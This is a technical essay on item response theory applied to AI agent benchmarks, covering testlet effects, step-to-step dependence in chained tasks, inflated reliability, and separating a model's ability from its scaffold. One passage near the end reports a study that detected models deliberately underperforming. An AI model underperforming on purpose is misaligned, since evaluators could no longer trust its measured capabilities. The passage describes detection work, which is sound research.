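The trip agent with ability 1 passes a hotel step with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2 with probability 0.73 when γ is 0. The probability falls to 0.40 on a travel site where γ is 0.7 and rises to 0.92 where γ is −0.7. If half of all sites are of each kind, the agent passes 66% of such steps overall. The product rule then predicts that it will pass two steps on the same site 43% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Steps within any one site are still independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied once γ is known.

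The original 1999 version used the normal curve instead of the logistic one, so that P = Φ(a(θ − b − γ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The two curves nearly coincide if the logistic discrimination is about 1.7 times as large. The original also assumed that testlet effects had the same variance on every testlet. Later versions estimate a separate variance for each testlet and allow for lucky guesses and graded answers. *User's Guide for SCORIGHT (Version 3.0)* (Wang, Bradlow and Wainer, 2005) describes the software for fitting these later versions.

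### What the testlet variance measures

In the model, testlet effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance of general ability is fixed at 1, so a testlet variance of 0.5 means that the effects on that testlet have half the variance of general ability. A test taker's effective ability on a testlet is θ − γ, and the correlation between effective abilities on two testlets with this variance is 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

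Among test takers of equal ability, results on two items from the same passage agree more often than results on items from different passages if the variance σ² is above 0, and no more often if it is 0. SCORIGHT estimates σ² with a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior distribution for every unknown quantity, then repeatedly draws plausible values for the abilities, item parameters, testlet effects and variances, given the test results. The average of the draws for σ² is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty. The software can also relate the variance to features of a testlet, such as passage length.

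According to Wang and colleagues, testlet effects with variances of 0.5 and above affect the conclusions that users draw from a test. The size of these effects differs greatly between tests. In *A General Bayesian Model for Testlets*, Wang, Bradlow and Wainer (2002) found significant effects in a North Carolina test of computer skills but none in a test of spoken English.

### A limit on precision

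Suppose that a test has D testlets, all with variance σ². However many items testlet 1 contains, they can reveal only θ − γ₁, the test taker's effective ability on that testlet. With endless items, the test would measure θ − γ₁, θ − γ₂ and so on exactly. The natural estimate of general ability is their average:

θ − (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_D)/D

The error in this estimate is the average of D independent testlet effects, so its variance is σ²/D. With five testlets and a variance of 0.5, the error variance cannot fall below 0.1, so the standard error is at least about 0.32. A 95% interval would still extend about 0.62 in each direction, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

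For a limited number of items n in each testlet, the error variance is approximately

(σ² + 1/(nI))/D

where I is the information that one item gives about effective ability. In the logistic model I is a²P(1 − P), or 0.25 for an item with discrimination 1 that the test taker has an even chance of passing. With five testlets of such items, the standard errors are:

| Items per testlet | Assuming independent items | With testlet variance 0.5 |
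|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.32 |

One of these testlets, however long, gives no more information about general ability than eight independent items would. Spreading the items over more testlets works much better. Dividing 100 items into 20 testlets of five instead of five testlets of 20 lowers the standard error from 0.37 to 0.25. *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* (Li, 2009) corrects overstated precision with a ratio of variances, a calculation closely related to effective sample size.

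Bradlow and colleagues warn that an adaptive test that ignores testlet effects may stop too early. Suppose the test stops when its estimated standard error reaches 0.30. With five testlets of the kind in the table, the estimate under the standard model reaches 0.30 after 45 items, nine per testlet. The actual standard error at that point is 0.43, and adding more items from the same five testlets would never reduce it to 0.30.

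A Bayesian estimate can do slightly better than the limit, because it also uses the distribution of ability among all test takers. In the example, this pulls each estimate towards the average and lowers the minimum from 0.32 to 0.30. The limit also depends on what the evaluator wants to know, because testlet effects are errors only when the evaluator draws conclusions about sites outside the test. If a company will use an agent only on the five travel sites in its test, it wants to know the agent's effective ability on those sites, testlet effects included.

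#### Simulations and exam data

Bradlow and colleagues fitted the standard and extended models to a published form of the SAT, the US university entrance exam. They also simulated tests and found that the overstatement of precision depended on how much the testlet effects varied and how the items were grouped, as the formula implies.

Ignoring dependence within testlets affects estimates of item parameters less than estimates of precision. Li, Li and Wang (2010), in *Application of a General Polytomous Testlet Model to the Reading Section*, simulated 2,000 test takers answering 14 questions on each of three passages. When the researchers ignored the dependence, the typical error in estimated item difficulty was 0.07 with small testlet effects and 0.11 with larger ones, while the difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. The effect on reliability and test information was relatively larger.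 By a rough calculation, the testlet variances in the two conditions were about 0.2 and 0.8. With only three passages, the standard error of ability could therefore be no lower than about 0.26 and 0.51, respectively.

Eckes (2014), in *Examining testlet effects in the TestDaF listening section*, found the same pattern in two sittings of a German exam for foreign students, with 2,859 and 2,214 test takers. Each sitting had three listening passages and 25 questions. The testlet variance was small for two passages and moderate, but still below 0.5, for the third, a radio interview. The testlet model and the standard model, which ignores the passages, gave very similar item parameters and almost perfectly correlated ability estimates, so the choice of model hardly changed how test takers ranked. But the standard model understated the measurement error, which made differences between test takers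 look more certain than they were.

Eckes notes that simulation studies generally treat testlet variances below 0.25 as negligible. This rule may be too lenient for a test with few testlets, since three testlets, each with a variance of 0.25, still keep the standard error above 0.28.

### Inflated score reliability

Test makers often estimate score reliability with coefficient alpha, which compares the variances of a test's parts with the variance of the total score:

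alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total)

where k is the number of parts. The formula treats agreement between parts as evidence of real differences between test takers. If the parts are single items, it therefore also counts the agreement that comes from a shared passage.

A simplified example shows the size of the error. Suppose that a test has five testlets of four items, and that each item score is the sum of ability (variance 1), a testlet effect (variance 0.5) and independent noise (variance 4). Ability contributes 400 to the variance of the total score, the testlet effects 40 and the noise 80. The true reliability is therefore 400/520 ≈ 0.77. Each item has a variance of 5.5, so with items as the parts,

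alpha = 20/19 × (1 − 110/520) ≈ 0.83

Each testlet total has a variance of 40. With the testlet totals as the parts,

alpha = 5/4 × (1 − 200/520) ≈ 0.77

which is correct. With 20 items in each testlet, the item-based figure rises to 0.96 while the true reliability is 0.88. More items would push the item-based figure towards 1, but the true reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5/5) ≈ 0.91.

Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, showed how to calculate reliability with testlets as the unit. They found that the traditional figures for two reading tests, each with four testlets, were substantially too high. For the German exam, Eckes used a reliability measure based on the item response models. The standard model gave 0.76 and 0.82 for the two sittings, and the testlet model gave 0.71 and 0.74. To reach the standard model's figures, the exam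 would need about 7 more items in the first sitting and 15 in the second. This calculation assumes that new items add as much information as the old ones, so they would need new passages.

A test with lower reliability is not necessarily a worse test. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses the plausible loss of reliability in the SAT after 1994, when the exam put more emphasis on questions about passages. A test maker may accept such a loss to include more realistic tasks, but measuring the loss requires a calculation that accounts for the testlets.

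### Detecting dependence with Q3

Before fitting a testlet model, an evaluator can check whether items depend on each other after accounting for ability. Wendy Yen, a testing researcher, proposed the Q3 statistic for this in 1984. The evaluator:

1. fits a standard item response model,
2. subtracts each test taker's predicted probability of passing an item from the actual result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,
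3. correlates these differences, called residuals, for two items across all test takers.

If the model predicts a 0.73 chance that the trip agent passes the hotel step, the residual is 0.27 for a pass and −0.73 for a failure. When test takers with positive residuals on one item also tend to have positive residuals on another, the two items share something besides general ability.

Locally independent items have an expected Q3 slightly below zero, about −1/(n − 1) for a test of n items. It is negative because each person's ability is estimated from the same answers, so an unexpectedly good result on one item raises the predictions for the others. For the 25 questions in the German exam, the expected value is about −0.04. Eckes calculated Q3 for all 300 pairs of questions, and the four highest values in each sitting came from the radio interview. They ranged from 0.14 to 0.18 in the first sitting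 and from 0.12 to 0.29 in the second. A plausible cause is that most of these questions concerned statements by the same speaker on closely related points.

Detecting dependence with Q3 requires many test takers. With 2,859 people, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.02, so even a Q3 of 0.14 is easy to distinguish from zero. With 20 AI agents, the standard error is about 0.22, and chance alone would produce many values larger than those in the German exam. A high Q3 also doesn't show whether two items share a cause or one affects the other.

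### Alternatives to the testlet model

#### One graded score per testlet

The simplest alternative is to score a whole testlet as one item, with a result such as 3 out of 5. Wainer and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Paul Rosenbaum that a single ability can still explain the relations between testlets when the items within each testlet are dependent. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show how this works in a model where the probability of a testlet score s is proportional to

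e^(sθ − η_s)

with a separate number η_s for each possible score. These numbers absorb the dependence within the testlet, so nobody has to specify which items affect each other. In exchange, the analysis loses the information about which items the test taker passed.

The proof covers interactions between items that are equally strong for all test takers. A testlet effect varies from person to person, so graded scoring may not fully account for it. Eckes also tried a related graded model on the German exam and got even higher reliability figures than with the independent-items model, though the analysis had to merge some of the lower scores, partly because the software allowed at most nine score levels. Scoring by testlet therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of precision.

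Graded scores are easy to assign to chained tasks, because a grader only has to count the steps that an agent completes before it fails, but the numbers η_s do not measure how hard the steps are. Verhelst and Verstralen imagine pupils who add 1/2 and 0.25, divide by 0.03, and then either take a square root or solve an integral that almost nobody can solve. In both versions, 45% of pupils at a certain ability stop after the first step and another 45% complete at least the second. With the square root, 15% stop after the second step and 30% finish. With the integral, nearly all of the 45% stop after the second step.

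To estimate the second step's parameter, the partial credit model compares the pupils who score 2 with those who score 1. Of these pupils, 15/(15 + 45) = 25% score 2 when the step after the division is the square root, and 45/(45 + 45) = 50% do when it is the integral. The division appears harder when the step after it is easier, although the division has not changed. Models that follow the order of the steps avoid this problem.

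#### The bifactor model

In the testlet model, the discrimination a multiplies both ability and the testlet effect, so an item that is more sensitive to one is also more sensitive to the other. The bifactor model gives each item two separate discriminations, one for general ability and one for the testlet. A question about the main argument of a passage might then depend mostly on reading ability, while a question about a technical term depends mostly on knowing the subject.

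Rijmen (2009), in *Three Multidimensional Models for Testlet-Based Tests*, compared the models on 13,508 people who answered 20 reading questions about four passages. A lower deviance means a better fit:

| Model | Parameters | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 40 | 322,780 |
| Testlet | 44 | 321,694 |
| Bifactor | 60 | 321,293 |

The bifactor model fitted best even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the ratio between an item's two discriminations varied widely within each passage. But the testlet model achieved 73% of the total improvement with only four extra parameters, so it may be the better choice when data are scarce.

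Rijmen also found that the independent-items model mostly gave somewhat lower discriminations than the bifactor model. Leaving out the testlet effects adds unexplained variation to every answer, which makes the link between ability and success look weaker. Dependence typically biases discriminations upward, so the direction of the bias depends on the test.

Another option is to model a separate ability for each passage and allow these abilities to be correlated. Li and colleagues found that such a model fitted several real reading tests better than a testlet model with separate discriminations. If results on AI agents followed this pattern, a separate score for each environment might describe them better than one general score.

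#### Covariance models and networks

The variance of a testlet effect cannot be negative, so the effect can only make the items in a testlet more alike. But steps can also compete. If an agent has a fixed time limit, a long search for the right flight may leave too little time for the hotel, so success on one step goes with failure on the other. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke (2020), in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*, model the covariance between items directly instead of giving each person a testlet effect, and allow it to be negative. In their simulations, this model was more accurate than the testlet model when testlets had few items, there were few test takers or the dependence was weak.

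All these models require the evaluator to know in advance which items belong together. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review, describes network models that can find these links from the data. Each item is a point, and a line joins two items that remain dependent after accounting for ability and the other items. The lines have no direction, so a link between the flight step and the hotel step does not show which one affects the other.

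### Agents and environments as test takers and testlets

The testlet model applies to agents if we treat each agent as a test taker, each environment as a testlet and each step as an item. If an agent handles one travel site unusually badly, its γ is positive for every step on that site. The number of environments then limits how precisely we can estimate an agent's general ability. If the testlet variance across the eleven worlds of APIFlow-Bench were 0.5, the standard error of that estimate could not fall below √(0.5/11) ≈ 0.21, however many jobs each world contained.

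Agents differ from pupils in that they can take the same test many times. In a single run, the testlet effect combines a lasting weakness in one environment with bad luck in that run, such as an early misreading of a date. Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. If the lasting part has variance σ²(environment) and the part specific to a run has variance σ²(run), the limit for R runs in each of D environments is

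(σ²(environment) + σ²(run)/R)/D

Suppose again that there are five environments and the two variances add up to 0.5. Ten runs per environment reduce the minimum standard error from 0.32 to 0.10 if all the variation comes from luck in individual runs, but leave it at 0.32 if all the variation comes from lasting weaknesses.

Estimating the variances is harder for agents because there are so few agents. Even if an evaluator knew the exact testlet effects of all 19 APIFlow-Bench models in one world, the standard error of that world's estimated variance would be about a third of the variance itself. Assuming an equal variance in all eleven worlds, as the 1999 model did, would reduce this to about a tenth. These calculations treat the 19 models' effects as independent, but models with similar training may do poorly in the same worlds.

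The larger problem is that the testlet model ignores the order of the steps. A testlet effect applies equally to every step in an environment, including the steps before anything went wrong. Suppose one agent passes the first ten steps of a 20-step chain and fails the last ten, while another alternates between passing and failing. If all steps have the same discrimination, the model gives both agents the same estimate of effective ability in that environment. The first pattern suggests that an error at step 11 caused the later failures, but the model cannot represent this.

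The effect is also symmetric. If two steps are equally difficult and discriminating, the model makes passing only the first exactly as likely as passing only the second. But in a chain where the hotel page appears only after a successful flight booking, passing only the hotel step is impossible. Recording unreached steps as failures adds to the error. If an agent fails at step 3 of 20 and never reaches the rest, the model is fitted to 18 failures and estimates a severe weakness in that environment, although the run contains evidence of only one failure.

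A testlet model can reproduce the trip agent's flight and hotel results exactly, whichever kind of dependence produced them, and still mispredict the effect of giving the agent a correct flight booking. Supplying the booking does not change the agent's γ on the site, so the model always predicts that the hotel success rate will stay the same. That prediction is wrong if some of the hotel failures came from wrong flight dates.

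## Models in which one step changes the next

Testlet models leave out any effect of one step on the next, but other models from educational testing let the result of one item change the probability of passing a later one. *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality* (Spray and Ackerman, 1987) gives an example with three questions about the angles in one figure. The second question depends on the first and the third on the second, so a pupil who gets the first angle wrong may lose all three marks.

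### Order and combination dependence

In 1997, the testing researchers Hoskens and De Boeck distinguished order dependence, in which earlier items affect later ones, from combination dependence, in which items affect each other symmetrically. In *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions*, Balázs and De Boeck link order dependence to chains of items, and combination dependence to items that overlap in wording or in the thinking they require. In 2008, Marais and Andrich made a similar distinction between response dependence and trait dependence. Noventa and colleagues explain that the two pairs of terms do not match exactly. Combination dependence is an interaction between particular items, whereas trait dependence comes from an additional ability, such as skill with one travel site.

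A chained task has order dependence by definition. It usually has trait dependence too, because its steps share an environment. Combination dependence appears when two steps are nearly the same. Noventa and colleagues give the example of the sums 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, where a pupil knows both or neither. If a grader checks the same confirmation number twice and counts them as two steps, the second check adds no evidence.

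### A constant shift in the log odds

Marais and Andrich start from the Rasch model, in which every item has a discrimination of 1. The log odds of passing an item, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then simply θ − b. In their model of response dependence, the result of step 1 moves the log odds of step 2 up or down by a constant d:

- after a pass on step 1, the log odds are θ − b₂ + d
- after a failure on step 1, they are θ − b₂ − d

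The shift d is on the same scale as difficulty. In *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, Andrich and Kreiner estimate d as a change in the second item's difficulty and argue that this is easier to interpret than other measures of dependence.

Suppose that the trip agent has ability 1, that the flight, hotel and itinerary steps have difficulties 0, 1 and 0, and that d is 1. To keep the example short, the itinerary depends only on the hotel.

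| Step | Pass rate after a pass | Pass rate after a failure | Pass rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | | | 0.73 |
| Hotel | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Itinerary | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

All three steps pass in 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 47% of runs. Multiplying the rates in the last column gives only about 32%. The hotel step's difficulty is 0 after a correct flight booking and 2 after a wrong one, so it is never the stated 1.

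Hoskens and De Boeck built their models differently. They give each pattern of results a weight, then divide by the sum of the weights. For two steps with combination dependence, the probability of results x₁ and x₂ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) is proportional to

exp[x₁(θ − b₁) + x₂(θ − b₂) + c·x₁x₂]

where c is the strength of the interaction. The order version instead adds an amount δ to the exponent when both steps pass and subtracts δ when only step 1 passes. Multiplying this out gives the combination formula again, with c = 2δ and b₁ higher by δ. With two steps, the two versions therefore fit any set of results equally well, and the choice between them changes only the reported difficulty of step 1.

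These weights also make the predicted result of an early step depend on the difficulty of a later one, which is awkward for chains. If both difficulties equal the agent's ability and c is 1, the predicted pass rate on step 1 is 0.65. If step 2 becomes impossible, that prediction drops to 0.50. Balázs and De Boeck note this backward influence and add that item difficulties lose their natural meaning in such models. The constant-shift model suits a chained task better because it follows the chain rule, so the hotel step doesn't affect the predicted result of the flight step.

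### The sequential model

In many chained tasks, a failure ends the run or makes the next step unavailable. The sequential model, which the statistician Gerhard Tutz developed for items scored in stages, describes this case. Each step has a difficulty that applies only to test takers who passed all the steps before it:

P(pass step j | reached step j, θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b_j)))

The probability of completing exactly s steps is the product of the first s pass rates and the failure rate at step s + 1.

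For the same trip agent, difficulties of 0, 0 and −1 give pass rates of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88 among the runs that reach each step. Those are the rates after a pass in the constant-shift model, so the two models agree on where runs first fail:

| Result | Constant-shift model | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|
| First failure at the flight | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| First failure at the hotel | 0.20 | 0.20 |
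| First failure at the itinerary | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| No failure | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Itinerary passes, whatever came before | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The models differ only in what happens after a failure, so runs that stop at the first failure contain no information about d. To measure how much a wrong flight harms the hotel booking, an evaluator has to let some runs continue with the wrong flight.

Under a strict sequential model, an agent that fails the flight step has zero probability of passing the hotel step, but a grader may still record a pass by mistake. Noventa and colleagues allow for this by giving each item a chance of a lucky pass and a chance of a careless error. In one of their two-item examples, 0.3% of test takers pass only the second item. A lucky-pass rate of 0.6% on that item would produce this figure, because half of the test takers failed the first.

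### Antedependence models

The itinerary needs confirmation numbers from both the flight and the hotel, so a model that looks back only one step leaves something out. In an antedependence model, each result depends on a fixed number of results before it, and the strength of the dependence can differ from position to position. For steps that pass or fail, a version that looks back two steps could be

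log odds of passing step j = θ − b_j + d_j·x_(j−1) + e_j·x_(j−2)

where d_j and e_j are the effects of passing the previous step and the one before that. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data* (2026) proposes antedependence models for testlets and fits them with Bayesian methods.

Limiting the model to recent steps keeps the number of parameters manageable. A 20-step chain has more than a million combinations of a step and the passes and failures before it, too many to estimate a separate pass rate for each. If each step depends only on the result of the one before, the model has 19 effects to estimate, compared with 190 if every earlier step has a separate effect.

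The effects of earlier steps on later ones can differ in sign as well as size. Jin and Siu (2025), in *Modeling Directional Testlet Effects on Multiple Open‐Ended Questions*, modelled tests in which the score on an earlier answer raises or lowers the scores on later ones, and found both directions in a single history exam. The model with a common shift d for the whole chain would average these effects, which could cancel out.

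More flexible models can also find patterns that do not last. Tuerlinckx and De Boeck (1998), in *Modeling Local Item Dependencies in Item Response Theory*, gave a yes-or-no questionnaire in Polish to people who could not understand it, so the content gave them no reason to prefer either answer. The analysis found an interpretable pattern of dependence in the first part, but it did not hold for the whole questionnaire.

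### Selection among survivors

Pooling easy and hard tasks made the pass rate rise along the chain, and differences between runs of one task can do the same. Suppose an agent passes each step with probability 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.5 in the other half. The overall pass rate on step 1 is 0.70. The better runs make up 64% of those that reach step 2, so the pass rate there is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76. They make up 76% of those that reach step 3, where the pass rate is 0.81, although no run's probability of passing a step has changed.

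An evaluator could easily mistake this for order dependence. If runs continue after a failure, those that failed step 1 pass step 2 only 57% of the time, because most of them are of the worse kind. Fitting the constant-shift model to the rates of 0.76 and 0.57 gives d ≈ 0.43, even though correcting the result of step 1 would not change the chance of passing step 2.

Selection can also hide a real decline. Suppose the pass rate in every run falls by five percentage points per step, from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.80 in half the runs and from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.40 in the other half. The observed pass rates among runs that reach each step are then 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71, which look constant even though the agents get worse at every step. Frailty is the term in survival analysis for hidden differences of this kind between tasks.

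### Steps that a run never reaches

When a run never gets a valid flight, there is no hotel result to recover. The result is missing because of how the run was going, so the runs with a hotel result are not a random sample of all runs. This differs from accidentally losing a file of test results, where the results existed and the loss had nothing to do with whether they were passes or failures. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) makes a similar point about timed exams. Test takers who do not reach one item also miss all the later ones, which makes the missing results depend on each other.

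In the example of the better and worse runs, the treatment of unreached steps changes the apparent pass rates a great deal:

| Treatment of unreached steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Left out | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Avoided by starting every run at the step with correct inputs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The three steps are equally hard. Scoring unreached steps as failures makes step 3 look much harder than step 1, and leaving them out makes step 3 look easier. Neither 0.43 nor 0.81 predicts how the agent would do if a person completed the first two steps and handed the agent the third.

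Spray and Ackerman measured how scoring such steps as failures affects estimates of ability by simulating 1,000 people taking a 50-item test. In one version, eight items formed a sequence in which everyone who missed an item also missed all the later ones. A standard model that assumed local independence underestimated ability by 0.13 on average, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. When all the items were independent, the average error was 0.01. The largest underestimate was 1.65 with the sequence and 1.05 without it. The errors could be much larger in an agent benchmark where every item belongs to such a sequence.

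Leaving out unreached steps is correct in the sequential model if all runs with the same ability have the same chance of passing any given step. This condition fails if runs also differ by luck, as in the example above. It also fails in a comparison of agents if one agent reaches the hard steps only in its best runs and another reaches them in nearly all of its runs.

When a run stops at its first failure, giving each testlet one graded score avoids the choice. It also loses no information, because the number of steps completed determines which steps passed, which one failed and which were never attempted. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* shows that a combined score for two items can absorb the first item's effect on the second, and Jin and Siu found the same for testlets in simulations. But the size of that effect cannot be recovered from the combined score.

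### Separating shared difficulty from a real effect

Statistical fit alone is a weak guide to the source of the dependence. Spray and Ackerman simulated people with only one ability and checked whether the data showed signs of a second. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of correlation among items and measures the size of each. With independent items, the second pattern had a size of 0.97, about what a single item contributes. The size was 1.61 when, in a sequence of five items, a miss cut the chance of passing the next item to a fifth of its usual value. It was 3.56 when the first of six items completely determined the other five. Strong order dependence thus looked like a second ability, but data with weaker dependence still seemed to have only one source.

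Shared testlet effects can also be mistaken for directional effects. When Jin and Siu fitted their directional model to data generated with shared testlet effects, it estimated positive effects of earlier answers on later ones. The directional model did not fit these data better than a testlet model, so comparing the fit would have given some warning. When the data did contain directional effects, adding extra abilities did not adequately account for them.

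#### Repeated runs

Evaluators who run an agent several times on each task can check whether the result of step 1 in one run predicts the result of step 2 in a *different* run of the same task. Any such link comes from lasting differences between tasks, because a step can only affect later steps in its own run.

Suppose an agent passes each step with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.5 on the other half. The chance of passing step 1 in one run and step 2 in another run of the same task is 0.53, the same as the chance of passing both in one run. If the probability instead varies from run to run of the same task, the chance across two separate runs is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and only steps in the same run are correlated. Repeated runs can therefore identify differences in difficulty that persist across runs, but they cannot separate luck that affects a whole run from a real effect of step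 1.

#### Randomised starting states

The experiment in which we supply the agent's flight booking is cleanest when a coin toss decides whether the booking is correct. Luck and difficulty then have the same distribution in both groups, so any systematic difference in hotel success comes from the booking. In the constant-shift example, the pass rates would be 0.73 and 0.27, and their log odds would differ by 2, which is 2d.

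| Source of the dependence | Step 1 predicts step 2 in another run of the task | A randomly assigned step 1 result changes step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting difficulty of a task | Yes | No |
| Luck that affects a whole run | No | No |
| Effect of one step on the next | No | Yes |

More than one row can apply at once. Detecting small effects also requires many runs. An evaluator needs about 150 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 0.75 and 0.60 at the usual 5% significance level.

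The result depends on what the evaluator supplies. A flight on the wrong day may do less harm than no flight at all, so the wrong bookings should resemble those the agent makes itself. The result also depends on whether the agent receives only the booking or also the conversation that led to it. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's conversation history, so they measured a different effect from a wrong entry in a travel site's database. If the evaluator copies whole conversations from earlier runs, those conversations may also carry over the understanding or confusion that caused the earlier result, which brings back the shared cause that the coin toss was meant to remove.

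#### Steps presented alone

Testing each step alone, with correct inputs, takes less compute because no run has to get through the earlier steps. In the survivor example, the agent would pass each step alone 70% of the time, which would show that the rise from 70% to 81% in the full chain was not due to the steps themselves.

However, the same result could occur if the agent learned during the chain. It might learn from the flight site how dates work on the hotel site, and a fresh start would remove that knowledge. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* covers this kind of dependence in human tests, including versions in which people learn only from correct answers, or learn different amounts from correct and incorrect ones. To separate learning from selection, an evaluator could give some runs a record of successful earlier steps and other runs the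 same correct inputs without the record. A higher pass rate with the record would mean that the earlier work itself helps.

### Inflated discrimination

The upward bias in discrimination is largest when one step is impossible without another. To reproduce data in which nobody passes the hotel step without passing the flight step, a model that assumes local independence has to make both items extremely sensitive to ability. In an example from Noventa and colleagues with items of difficulty 0 and 2, 5.4% of test takers pass only the harder item when both discriminations are 1. That share falls to almost zero when both are 10, and it would reach exactly zero only if they were infinite.

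Milder dependence has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose two steps each have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the agent's ability, and the shift d is 1. A slightly more able agent does better on step 2 partly because it is more likely to have passed step 1. The overall pass rate on step 2 therefore rises 25% more steeply with ability than without dependence, so the step appears to have a discrimination of 1.25.

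The dependence also changes how much information the two steps give about ability:

| Case | Information from two steps |
|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.50 |
| d = 1, dependence included in the model | 0.45 |
| d = 1, dependence ignored | 0.64 |
| d = −1, dependence included in the model | 0.45 |
| d = −1, dependence ignored | 0.28 |

Sideridis (2011) reports in *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability in the Rasch Model* that Tuerlinckx and De Boeck reached the same conclusion about positive effects in 2001. Two items that interact positively provide less information than two independent ones, so a model that treats them as independent overstates the information they provide. Jin and Siu found matching errors in their simulations. Their estimates of score reliability were too high when they ignored positive effects and too low when they ignored negative ones.

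Statistical tests may miss dependence between steps. Sideridis reports Tuerlinckx and De Boeck's finding that a standard test for interactions has little power unless many items interact or the interactions are extreme. In his own study, 94 psychology students solved five tangram puzzles. When he accounted for a link between the last two, the estimated difficulty of the fifth puzzle fell. Most benchmarks test few agents, which makes dependence even harder to detect, as it does with Q3.

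*Item discrimination* warns that high discrimination can be a symptom of an item that gives able people a special advantage beyond their ability. Test makers often treat highly discriminating items as the best ones and give them more weight. The late steps of a chain can give stronger agents this kind of advantage, because those agents more often reach them with the right flight, hotel and confirmation numbers. Selecting steps by their estimated discrimination would then favour those that depend most on earlier results, and count the same early success several times.

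## Applying item response models to AI benchmarks

Testing researchers developed item response models for exams that thousands of unrelated people each take once. The test takers on AI benchmarks are often few and closely related, and they can repeat a test many times. An agent's ability also depends on the software around its language model.

### Language models as test takers

Some of these differences help the evaluator. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, point out that language models do not tire or improve with practice, so every model can answer every question. They fitted an item response model to each of five question sets, using answers from 3,467 to 4,680 language models per set. Agents that carry out long tasks are much scarcer. APIFlow-Bench's published analysis covers 19 models, and the best-known data on long software tasks cover 26.

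Large numbers can also mislead. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and note that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If the results of n models on an item have a correlation r after accounting for ability, their pass rate is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With a correlation of just 0.05, 4,000 models are worth about 20 independent ones, and 19 models are worth 10.

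Evaluators can leave out models that are near-copies of other models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) chose 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Part of any such correlation is harmless, because even unrelated models tend to pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones.

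If pupils of a certain ability have a 70% chance of passing an item, each of them might pass 70% of the time, or 70% of them might always pass and the rest never. A single exam cannot distinguish these possibilities, but the difference matters when a model is run repeatedly. For language models, the evidence points towards the second. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on more than 5,000 questions. By comparing models' answers with earlier answers, they detected 94% to 97% of the cases in which the model had been swapped or told to underperform throughout. This would not work if a model's successes and failures were mostly luck. They also found 41 pairs of models with closely matched abilities that disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions, but chance alone could explain that number, since two models that each pass every question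 with probability 0.88 would disagree on about 21% of them.

### Separating the model from its software

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the software around it, which they call the scaffold:

log odds of success = θ(model) + θ(software) − b(task)

Suppose a model has ability 1 and a task has difficulty 1. The agent succeeds with probability 0.62 if its software has ability 0.5, and with probability 0.38 if its software has ability −0.5. Software that adds 1 to one model's log odds of success adds 1 to every other model's.

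The researchers used public results from four coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test agents on fixing problems in existing code, Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests them on command-line tasks, and GSO tests them on making programs faster. The same combination of model and software rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or the same software often does, so the researchers could put the benchmarks on one scale.

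They also predicted the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. They used a language model to turn this material into numerical features and ratings, then fitted a regression relating these to the difficulty of tasks that agents had already attempted.

The table gives prediction accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The baselines use simple success rates. The last column shows an item response model fitted to data that included the results it was predicting.

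| New element | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | With all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of model and software | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairing of model and software | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
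| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

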